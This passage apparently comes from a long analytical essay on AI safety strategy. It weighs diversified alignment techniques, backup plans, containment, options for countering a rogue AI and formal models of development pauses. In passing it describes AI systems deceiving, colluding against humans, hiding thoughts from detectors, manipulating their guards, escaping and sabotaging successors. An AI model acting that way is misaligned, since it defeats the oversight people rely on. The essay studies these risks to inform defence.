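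Scientist AI and IDA have fewer weaknesses but would cost much more or perform worse, so competing companies are unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such work. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering because, on their analysis, at least one of the two withstands each condition except bad generalisation. Bad generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, so it is the table's best candidate for a common cause of failure.

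These judgements are much less certain than they look in a table. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and in places their text is less favourable than their table. They write that the AIs working on separate subtasks in IDA may be prone to deception and collusion, and that very high capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, because even a system without goals could manipulate people or give them dangerous abilities. A "yes" in the table means only that failure is a real possibility. Two techniques with the same pattern might still fail on different occasions, so the table can't be used to determine a value of c.

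The techniques don't all fit together, either. Debate and IDA assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, which isn't how developers train today's leading models. Scientist AI would need a new design. The field can study all seven at once, but a developer may be able to use only some of them in one system.

Dung and Mai also left out safety testing, monitoring and governance, so their study is much more informative about diversifying within alignment research than about whether to add pauses or backup plans. They consider the omitted methods promising because these differ so much from the seven techniques. That difference is a good reason to expect a mixed strategy to have fewer shared weaknesses than a collection of training methods, but it isn't evidence that the additional measures work.

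### Needing every part or any part

So far, one success has been enough. Many plans have the opposite structure, in which one failure is enough to ruin them. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls these "depth-first" plans, because they follow one path to aligned superintelligence and every step on the path has to work. He uses Google's safety plan of April 2025 as an example, although he considers it the best plan from any leading AI company that he knows of. According to Dickens, it works only if all of these conditions hold:

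- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
- Google or somebody else can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
- Developers can align the AI that they use for alignment research, or easily notice if it is misaligned, or use it safely even if it is.
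- Google will use enough of its computing power to speed up alignment research, rather than something more profitable.
- An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten humanity's existence.
- An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment in principle.

If each condition were 90% likely and they were independent, all eight would hold 43% of the time. At 80% each, the figure drops to 17%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the conditions are likely to be correlated. If AI improves predictably, for example, developers are more likely to have time to respond and to know which capabilities to test for. If the eight conditions were each 90% likely and always held or failed together, the plan would succeed 90% of the time. Correlation therefore makes a plan that needs every condition more likely to succeed, but it makes a set of alternatives less likely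 to include one that works.

Dickens may also be asking the Google document to do more than its writers intended. Samuel Albanie, who worked on the document, says in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (AXRP, 2025) that it was meant to set out a technical research agenda. A research agenda doesn't have to cover every way things could go wrong, but if the company has no other plan for the cases this one leaves out, Dickens's criticism still applies.

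His alternative is a "breadth-first" plan, which includes one action that works if condition A holds, another that needs only B, and a third that needs only C. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three succeeds 12.5% of the time, while a plan that needs any one of them succeeds 87.5% of the time. This comparison leaves out the effort needed to prepare three actions properly, which brings back the question of returns to effort.

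Dickens wants both kinds of plan, and he finds some breadth in Google's. Google first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals, then adds controls to limit the harm if the training fails. He considers Barnett and Scher's report on four possible futures the broadest of the published plans. He thinks breadth matters most at the top level, where a company or government chooses among very different futures, such as fast or slow progress. He wants governments to require AI companies to plan for each future on a list. He cautions that he isn't sure what the companies' current plans are, because he began the article shortly after Google published its plan and finished it a year later.

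One reader of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests paying people to write stories about well-behaved AI for use as training data. This probably wouldn't do much, but it is cheap and doesn't interfere with anything else, so even a small chance of success could justify it. Another reader questions whether a broad plan can exist if one sixteen-hour training run could make an AI wildly superhuman without warning. He thinks the evidence on how AI improves with scale makes such a jump unlikely, but if he is wrong, most of the actions in a broad plan would fail together.

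*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* describes a third structure, in which a strategy needs all its parts, but success in one can partly make up for failure in another. The pillars are technical alignment research, careful decisions by whoever could deploy AGI, and coordination between them. In this model, avoiding catastrophe takes 100 points, which might come in roughly equal shares from the three pillars, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. Every pillar needs at least some progress, since even a cheap and simple solution to alignment does no good unless the leading developers adopt it.

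In one of the model's scenarios, Google DeepMind has a large alignment team and has almost finished an aligned AGI when it receives false information that Microsoft is about to deploy its own AGI. DeepMind's chief executive thinks its system is more likely to be safe than Microsoft's and deploys it before it is ready, and everyone dies. In another scenario, a president who thinks AI only needs kind treatment takes office and orders a compliant laboratory to deploy an unsafe system. In this model, all-or-nothing research can still succeed if someone finds a complete solution that is easy to recognise and adopt, but such a strong success on one pillar is assumed to be unlikely.

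This is a better argument for a mixed strategy than the general advice to diversify. Suppose, for simplicity, that all three pillars have to succeed independently, with chances of 50% for research, 50% for deployment decisions and 10% for coordination. The chance of survival is then 2.5%. Adding ten percentage points to research would raise it to 3%, while adding ten to coordination would raise it to 5%. When every part is necessary, effort does the most good where success is least likely, provided that it improves the chances there as much as it would elsewhere. It may not, since coordination could be the weakest pillar because nobody knows how to improve it. The calculation also ignores correlation, and the post warns against multiplying the three chances, since a more competent world would do better on all of them.

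### The central difficulty

A pessimist can accept this arithmetic and still reject the mixed strategy by arguing that its lesser measures have almost no chance of working. Nate Soares of MIRI made this argument in July 2022 in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He reviewed about a dozen proposals and concluded that most don't address the problem he expects to kill everyone.

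He calls that problem the "sharp left turn". He thinks an AI's abilities will at some point extend quickly to many areas outside its training, while its good behaviour will not. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave as many descendants as possible, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough. Similarly, an AI could behave well throughout training and then pursue something else once it became capable enough to have new options.

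Soares asks how each proposal would survive this change. Some researchers hope to train an AI to be truthful, so they can ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define. Others would train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares expects the second system to lose track of the first when the first starts thinking in new concepts. If it did keep up, it would be a powerful system that needed aligning too.

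He strongly supports interpretability research, but thinks it could solve the central problem only if the tools kept working after the sharp left turn, the AI's design allowed people to redirect it, and people understood the AI well enough to do so. He also endorses attempts at coordination, but doubts that they will succeed or provide enough time without a technical solution.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published a month earlier, gives further reasons to doubt the lesser measures. He argues that a halt by all the most powerful developers only delays the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software stops everywhere. If interpretability reveals that a moderately capable AI is planning to kill people, developers still won't know how to build a more capable one that isn't. Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to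 detect. AIs that are supposed to check each other could make a deal at humanity's expense. Containment works only on relatively weak systems, because a superintelligence could manipulate the people guarding it.

Yudkowsky also expects a common cause of failure, a fast gain in capability that breaks many of the conditions keeping an AI aligned at about the same time. He compares this to human evolution, in which several of the things that had kept human behaviour in line with evolution's "goal" broke down together. If he is right, safeguards that failed independently in tests would fail together during such a gain. He would, however, accept a powerful AI that could do what was needed with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

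Both arguments are weakest in their evidence for a sudden change. Evolution produced general intelligence only once that we know of, and AI developers can monitor and adjust their systems in ways that natural selection could not. Yudkowsky anticipates this sort of objection and replies that people shouldn't dismiss the one case that has happened. But a single case can't justify much confidence about a very different process. Soares says his view doesn't predict much more warning before the change than people already have. A period of steady, well-behaved AI therefore wouldn't refute his view, which makes it hard to test for anyone who doesn't already share it.

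His post is also less thorough than its conclusions might suggest. Most of its conversations with other researchers are imaginary, and he warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of their proposals in important ways. He presents the post as a summary of how he thinks about the field rather than a full argument against each approach.

### Stacking imperfect safeguards

Other researchers reject the demand that any one measure should solve the whole problem. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, a 2022 forum discussion, one participant describes safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and careful deployment. Engineers add safety margins and extra supports to a bridge so that it stays up when something breaks, but they don't try to make it indestructible. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that someone can imagine an AI defeating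 may still be worth having if it takes few resources and covers a weakness in the others.

The comparison with bridges is flawed because the weight on a bridge doesn't search for its weakest point. Computer security is a closer comparison, since people there use overlapping defences against intelligent opponents. Attackers still get through quite often, and although companies usually recover, a defence that sometimes fails is much less reassuring if one failure could be fatal.

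Supporters of stacking admit that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break every safeguard at once. They give two reasons why this would be hard. One is that the AI wouldn't know which safeguards its developers had used, and couldn't easily find out without setting off an alarm. This may help, but probably less than they hope, because developers train modern AI on huge amounts of internet text, which includes much of the published safety research.

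The better reason is that some safeguards make others harder to break. Developers can limit an AI's memory and computing power, or how hard it searches for the best way to reach its goal. Suppose an unrestricted AI had a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent safeguards, and such limits reduced each chance to 10%. Its chance of getting past all three would fall from 2.7% to 0.1%. The aim is to keep the AI's abilities limited enough for a safety margin to be useful.

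But limits also make an AI less useful. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that a sponge is safe too, but building one doesn't stop a less careful developer from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the first developers of AGI will have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He also thinks an AI that could do this would be too powerful for such limits to make it safe.

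But safe AI systems might not have to do anything so dramatic. They could help with alignment research, demonstrate the dangers of misalignment convincingly enough for governments to act, or strengthen the defences that a more capable AI would have to overcome. People would still have to solve alignment eventually, but they could have more time and better tools to do it. Stacking is therefore worthwhile even if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, as long as progress is gradual enough for these safe systems to come first.

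Even Soares, who wants the field to concentrate on one central problem, would like it to try as many different solutions as it can rather than bet on one. In his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the most central parts of alignment, and denies that the reason is that alignment is extraordinarily hard. He compares the field to one with many contingency plans and nobody working on "a Plan A". If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated approaches to the central problem, he would start to think the odds might be in humanity's favour, even if he didn't expect any particular approach to succeed. If each of a hundred approaches had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked.

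## Theory: what a backup plan of uncertain quality is worth

Most parts of a mixed strategy do some good alongside the others, but a backup plan matters only if the main approach fails. Its value depends on how likely the main approach is to fail, how likely the backup is to work if it does, and how much effort the backup takes from the main approach.

Let p be the chance that the main approach succeeds when it gets all the effort, and let s be the amount by which preparing a backup lowers that chance. If the main approach fails, the backup works with probability q. The total chance of survival is then (p − s) + (1 − p + s)q, so the backup adds

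(1 − p + s)q − s.

In words, this is the chance that the main approach fails, times the chance that the backup then works, minus how much preparing the backup lowers the main approach's chance of success. For a given q, people who are pessimistic about alignment have more reason to prepare backups, because they think the main approach is more likely to fail. But they are usually pessimistic about the backups too.

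### A worked example

Suppose the main approach alone gives a 20% chance of survival, and preparing a backup would cut this to 19%. There is a 30% chance that the backup is a decent plan, which would work one time in ten, and otherwise it is worthless. On average it works 3% of the time. The main approach now has an 81% chance of failing, so the backup adds 0.81 × 3%, or 2.4 percentage points, and the total chance of survival is 21.4%.

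If nobody can test the backup, its value depends only on this average, not on how uncertain its quality is. A plan known to have a 3% chance of working gives the same 21.4%, and so does one with a 3% chance of always working.

That changes if people can test the backup before committing to it. Suppose a perfect test lowers the main approach's chance of success by 0.2 points, and people prepare the backup only if it passes. The total rises to 21.9%. In the 70% of cases where the backup is worthless, the test avoids the full one-point reduction that preparing it would have caused, a gain of 0.7 points on average. With the same test, the plan that might be infallible would give 22.2%, while the plan known to work 3% of the time would gain nothing. Testing is more useful when a backup's quality could vary more.

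| Choice | Main approach | Added by the backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 20.0% | 0 | 20.0% |
| Backup without a test | 19.0% | 2.4 points | 21.4% |
| Backup only if it passes a perfect test | 19.5% | 2.4 points | 21.9% |
| Backup without a test, and people become careless | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 19.5% |

A test can also make an unpromising backup worth pursuing. If there were only a 10% chance that the backup was any good, preparing it without a test would lower the total to 19.8%, but testing it first would raise the total to 20.5%. Real tests make mistakes. In the original example, a test that let through half of all worthless plans would give 21.6%, barely better than no test.

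The last row of the table is the most worrying. A company that believes it can switch off a rogue system may be readier to build one, and a government may put off a pause because it thinks it has an emergency plan. In this example, the backup does more harm than good if it lowers the main approach's chance of success by more than about 2.5 percentage points, to below 17.5%. The people who prepare the backup may never notice this loss, because it comes from other people's decisions.

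### What the backup's chance has to include

It is easy to overestimate q. It has to be the backup's chance of success in cases where the main approach has failed, and whatever caused that failure may also cause the backup to fail.

People also have to notice the main plan's failure while they can still act. If they notice it only half the time, the backup's average chance falls from 3% to 1.5%, and the total from 21.4% to 20.2%. Some backups need years of preparation before anyone knows whether they are necessary. The Manhattan Project's implosion bomb was one of these, and it succeeded after another design failed. Other backups can be arranged in a series, like the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of political will.

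A drastic backup also needs a reliable trigger, because false alarms can outweigh its benefit. Suppose an emergency measure lowers the main approach's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points and would work in 0.5% of the cases where alignment failed. It would raise the total chance of survival from 20% to 20.3%. But if people also used it by mistake in 2% of the cases where alignment had worked, and this led to a catastrophe as bad as the one they feared, the total would fall to 19.9%.

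### Limiting what AI can do

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues in *Plan B in AI Safety approach* that nobody will align an arbitrarily powerful AI before somebody builds AGI. He thinks a proof of safety would be too complex and unreliable, that the work would need a superintelligent safety team, and that dangerous AI might appear as soon as 2030. He would instead limit AI's power through methods including "artificial stupidity", a small number of permitted uses, surveillance inside the system and several layers of containment. He also suggests modelling an AI on a real person, for instance by training it on that person's writings, to make it easier to understand.

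These limits have to work even if the AI tries to get around them, and still leave it useful enough that developers will accept them. They also have to apply to everyone, since one unrestricted AI could be enough for a catastrophe. Turchin's answer is a global "AI nanny", which would rely on worldwide surveillance and an agreement between nuclear powers. This ambitious fallback may be harder to achieve than a coordinated pause, and it could bring the kind of permanent central control that makes the future worse even if people survive. Turchin suggests putting a human-like AI or the first uploaded human mind in charge, but somebody would first have to make that system trustworthy.

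Limits have to be in place before an AI can get around them, and they don't help once it has escaped. Their main advantage is that developers can test them now by having people or other AI systems try to break through. Containment that can't hold a weak system won't hold a strong one, so a failed test is very informative, but a passed test gives much less evidence about stronger systems. The global part of the plan is almost impossible to test without building it.

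Some of Turchin's readers suggested more desperate measures, including colonies on Mars and radio messages asking aliens for help. One reasoned that humanity has nothing to lose by sending the messages because it can't go extinct twice, but another replied that the aliens might torture people.

### Following the lead of other superintelligences

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed a backup in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI the right values. His preferred goal for a superintelligence is humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Nobody could program that, so he looked for something simpler that might still turn out acceptably.

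His idea is to make the AI follow the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. Some of their creators may have solved alignment, and some of those AIs may care about beings like us. In an early version, the AI would copy whatever structures it thought alien AIs would build. But programmers would then have to define which copies are close enough. A large human is more like a small human than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, and this kind of similarity is hard to write in code. In another version, the AI would work out what instructions alien AIs would give if asked, and follow them.

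In the version Bostrom develops furthest, our AI wants alien AIs to build "cookies", small objects such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't build cookies in distant regions itself, so it has a reason to offer something in return. The two sides never communicate, but each predicts what the other would do and keeps its half of the bargain. This is called acausal trade. The alien AIs get some influence over ours, and the friendly ones might use it to help us.

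This goal doesn't have to replace the main one. If U₁ is the AI's main goal and U₂ is the share of alien AIs that build a cookie, Bostrom would combine them, leaving aside a tiny extra term, as

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

whenever U₁ is not negative. The weight γ sets how much the cookies matter. With γ = 0.1, an AI that ended up wanting only paperclips would still give up some resources for cookies. Bostrom imagines it controlling 10¹¹ galaxies and says it would trade away 10⁹ of them to get another 1% of alien AIs to build one. If aliens captured 1% of that value, 1% of them were friendly to humans, and friendly values had 1% of the say among those, people would still get a thousand galaxies. By his formula, the AI would actually give up only 10⁸ galaxies, so people would get a hundred. That would still be an enormous amount.

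Unusually for a backup, this one can work even if nobody notices that the main approach has failed, because the second goal is already in the AI. But developers have to install that goal before the AI becomes too powerful to change, which requires being able to install goals at all. Bostrom assumed that programmers would write the goals directly, but if training can't reliably produce the main goal, it may also fail to produce a second one, such as a desire for cookies.

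The rest of the plan works only if other superintelligences exist, guess what the cookie is, are willing to trade, and include enough friendly ones. Bostrom suggests filtering them by origin, for example favouring AIs that began as copies of brains if those seemed more likely to be friendly, but he doesn't claim to know which origins are best. Researchers could test whether a weak model learns a simple secondary goal, but they can't test how alien AIs would behave. Some of those AIs might have cruel values, so giving them influence could be worse than wasting the galaxies on paperclips.

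If the proposal succeeded but people lived comfortably under an AI they could never control, that wouldn't count as survival here. The proposal does better under a measure that gives credit for partial success. Bostrom argues more broadly that when human values need only a small share of vast resources, giving those values some weight may matter more than excluding everything else.

### Making people smarter

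Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in enhancing human intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might begin to see and correct their own flaws, for example by noticing when they were rationalising. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. That would help greatly with alignment if there is no second attempt. After speaking with biotechnology researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares think such enhancement seems possible.

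Human enhancement is attractive because people already have roughly human values, so making them smarter is mainly a problem in biology. Automated alignment researchers might be much faster, but someone has to make sure they are trustworthy. Enhancement might change people's values too, but their colleagues would at least be watching minds much more like their own.

Time is the greatest obstacle. If the method works on embryos, the first enhanced researchers won't be ready for about two decades. A treatment for adults would be faster, but none exists yet. Enhancement is too slow to be an emergency response, so people have to start long before they know that ordinary alignment research will fail, and they probably also need a long pause in AI development. As an illustration with invented numbers, if there is a 20% chance of getting enough time, a 50% chance that the biology then works and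 a 30% chance that the enhanced researchers then solve alignment, the plan has a 3% chance of succeeding.

Enhanced people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), tsvibt, a blogger who works on enhancement, reports that several people have raised this worry with him. In the formula, this effect lowers the main approach's chance of success, and the reduction could be large if most of the cleverest people go to work for AI companies. It is less of a problem if a pause is already in force.

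Enhancement is easier to test than most backups, at least in part. Researchers can measure whether a treatment is safe and improves people's reasoning, and stop if it fails on either count. They can't find out in advance whether better reasoners will solve alignment, and each result may take years.

### Stopping a rogue AI after it has spread

The last backups people would turn to are those for use after an AI has escaped. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assesses three options that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe.

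The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Each pulse is near full strength only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding would cut it tenfold. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. For the plan to work, the pulses would also have to hurt the AI more than they hurt people, who would lose much of their electricity and communications, and other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looks like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would be met.

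The internet has few central points of failure, so shutting it down is less practical than it sounds. One way is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routes that direct data, but most of those providers are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This may be easier, because nine of their twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

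Cutting physical connections would be more robust. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, but Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would remain. None of these measures would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to find it without the internet.

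Defenders might send other AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would try to delete it. Vermeer finds this more promising, partly because defenders could give a hunter whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. However, a hunter under strict limits might lose, and giving it enough independence to win might put it beyond human control. The hunter would also need to be aligned, even though the plan is meant for a situation in which alignment has already failed.

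Defenders could test such tools on isolated networks, though only against AIs weaker than the one they fear. They can rehearse the human response more fully. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to establish was who or what was responsible. This is the false-alarm problem again, because a government that mistakes a foreign attack for a rogue AI, or the reverse, could choose a disastrous response.

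Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore especially important. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which might work if people caught the AI early. So his paper is strong evidence against relying on a last-minute rescue by one country, but weaker evidence against emergency planning in general. Planning by people who would not otherwise work on alignment takes very little from the main approach. If it lowered the main approach's chance of success by 0.1 points in the earlier example, it would need to work only about once in 800 cases to be worthwhile, provided it didn't cause carelessness or false alarms.

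Defences built in advance may be a better investment. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Such protection would also help against an aligned AI used by a rogue state or by a company trying to seize power. It therefore has some value even if alignment succeeds, and the formula for a pure backup leaves that value out.

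### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further than the worry about carelessness. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only make her fall from higher up, so it is kinder to refuse.

They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

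- A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

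It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion highly implausible but think it is surprisingly hard to say which premise is wrong.

Optimists reject the first premise, arguing that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three replies. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also has to be nearly perfect, which gets much harder as the margin for error shrinks, while doing damage takes no precision. And if an AI's powers to protect and to harm grow together, a brief imbalance will eventually let harm through, and the later this happens, the worse the harm will be.

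These answers make failure more likely, but they don't make it certain. If the risk of failure were 10% in the first year and halved every year after that, the AI would have about an 81% chance of never failing, even though every year carried some risk. Cappelen and colleagues would doubt that the risk could fall that fast. Whether it could depends on how AI and safety research develop, which can't be determined from the example of the climber.

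When the outcome is uncertain, a safeguard's value depends on how many failures it prevents and how many it only postpones. In another invented example, people survive an early failure 90% of the time and a late one 20% of the time. With no safeguard, AI fails early in 60% of cases and late in the other 40%, so the chance of survival is 62%. A safeguard cuts early failures to 20%. If AI then fails late in 50% of cases and never fails in 30%, the chance of survival drops to 58%. If it fails late in 40% and never fails in 40%, the chance rises to 66%. The safeguard improves the chance of survival only if it prevents failure altogether in more than 35% of cases.

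A second group of replies accepts that safety measures make the first failure worse but considers the wider consequences. A serious accident might teach people more than a minor one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the original argument applies again to every later climb, and that betting on the benefits is dangerous. They take another example more seriously, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but we should obviously save it. Similarly, if catastrophe is inevitable, we might as well prevent the smaller accidents before it. They answer that catastrophe isn't certain, and that AI which seems safe may attract more funding and bring the catastrophe sooner. This answer is hard to reconcile with their first premise,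 although they define failure as something much smaller than the end of humanity.

The last reply is to cushion the fall, as most backup plans try to do. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation is valuable but doubt that it can keep up with AI's growing power to do damage. They also warn that mitigation can delay failures, or spread them out so that some happen much later and do far more harm. But they admit that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could also grab them as she fell.

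Their argument is most useful for distinguishing between backups. They concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal. If we judge only by survival, extinction is the maximum, so postponing a failure that would already kill everyone can't make it worse and may give people time to prevent it. Turchin's limits on AI's power and a pause both keep the climber closer to the ground. Containment is more like chalk if it leads developers to run a stronger system than they would otherwise risk.

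## Formal models: what a pause buys

A pause postpones the most dangerous AI systems, but it makes survival more likely only if something makes those systems safer in the meantime. Its value therefore depends on how much safety research people do during the pause and how productive that research is. Nobody knows how productive it will be, but a mathematical model can show how much a pause would improve the chance of survival at each possible level of productivity.

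### Four ways to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. About a week later came the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a group of forecasters proposed four options for the government:

1. Order a temporary pause. Companies could use their computing power only to serve customers, which would leave none for training better models.
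2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, so that only 5% remains for making models more capable.
3. Let companies automate AI research only with older models, for example ones that finished training at least nine months ago.
4. Cap the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit such as 1% a month.

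The AI Futures Project would start with the pause because it needs almost no preparation. It would then move on to either the minimum shares or the rule about older models, and introduce a cap on risk once competent assessors were ready. Its members wrote the proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

Minimum shares are hard to enforce because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The project proposes making companies publish what they do with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its products would then pay for all the research and give the results to its competitors. But companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The rule about older models delays when an AI could sabotage its successor's training, and it slows development most when AI research is accelerating fastest.

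The project considers a cap on risk the best option if governments can run it competently. Under a cap, a company that catches a model misbehaving has a reason to withdraw that model rather than just slow down. However, companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

The project illustrates the cap with an example that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which is much higher than many other forecasts. A cap would reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project estimates that the American lead is about a year, meaning that China would need that long to catch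 up if American development stopped.

### Holding a model and building a stronger one

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this example into equations. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is the rate at which it occurs, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe for a total of H is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11% when H is 0.12. A 75% probability corresponds to a total of 1.386.

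Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from holding a model of a given capability, since every month of use gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If F is capability, v is the speed at which it rises and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard per month is

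λ = [h(F) + k(F)v] × e^(−S).

The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

Slowing down affects step hazard and state hazard differently. Suppose a company takes twice as long over every gain in capability and learns nothing about safety. Its total step hazard stays the same because it makes the same gains, but its total state hazard doubles because it spends twice as long at each level. A steady slowdown without any safety research therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the company still has the model it has already built.

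In the worked example, hazard rises steeply with capability. The monthly figure starts at 0.0047 and has reached 1.20 by the time development finishes, even with the safety knowledge the company gains along the way. About three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

### A pause as a multiplier of research

Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. Nobody has measured it, so Gan works backwards from the project's guess that a cap would cut the risk to 40%. He treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues as usual and computing power doesn't grow. For such a pause to cut the risk to 40%, each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year only 36% of it would be left, so the total would fall from 1.386 to 0.493. Hazard during the pause would add 0.018, giving 0.511,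 which corresponds to a 40% risk.

This is the "fitted productivity", and most of his results depend on it. It is a forecast converted into a research rate using an extra assumption, and it does not measure what safety researchers have achieved.

The rate of learning also depends on what happens to the computing power. In normal times, Gan assumes, a company spends 50% of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. He also assumes that half of what it usually learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because staff can learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If that share is s, the company learns at

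½ + ½√(s/5%)

times its usual speed. A pause that moves the capability researchers' computing power to safety raises s to 55%, so the company learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. A pause that sends everything to customers lowers s to zero and halves the speed. At the fitted productivity, his formula gives these results for 12 months:

| Use of computing power for 12 months | Safety share | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed |
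|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Usual safety share | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 89% |
| All to safety research | 100% | 2.74 | 94% |

Two pauses of the same length can therefore differ more than fourfold in how much people learn. The AI Futures Project's first option is the kind that halves learning. It is the easiest pause to enforce, since inspectors only have to check that a company is serving customers. The project would like a pause to include a minimum amount of safety research, but says this would be more complicated because safety research is hard to tell from capability research. So the quickest pause to arrange may do little for survival.

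The multipliers depend on using a square root. With a fourth root, moving the capability researchers' computing power to safety would speed up learning by a factor of only 1.41. But as long as dedicated computing power helps at all, a pause is worth more when that power goes to researchers than when it goes to customers.

The assumption in these equations that safety knowledge accumulates smoothly, with every month of work removing the same fraction of the danger, matters more for all-or-nothing research. If alignment is a single problem and partial solutions are worthless, S stays at zero until someone solves it. A pause can still help by giving researchers more time to finish. In the earlier example of a problem of unknown difficulty, a pause that doubled the total work would raise the chance of success by 17 percentage points. So people who think only a full solution will work also have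 reason to want a pause, provided researchers can work on the problem during it.

### How much learning a ceiling requires

A government might want to promise both that monthly hazard will stay under a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan shows that these promises can conflict. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 0.016 for each.

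Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge has to reduce the hazard by at least that factor, so e^(−S) can be at most 1/57 and S must reach ln 57, or 4.05. That is nearly six halvings of the hazard. At the fitted productivity, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would add 0.236 to S each month. The minimum learning time is therefore 4.05 / 0.236, or 17.2 months.

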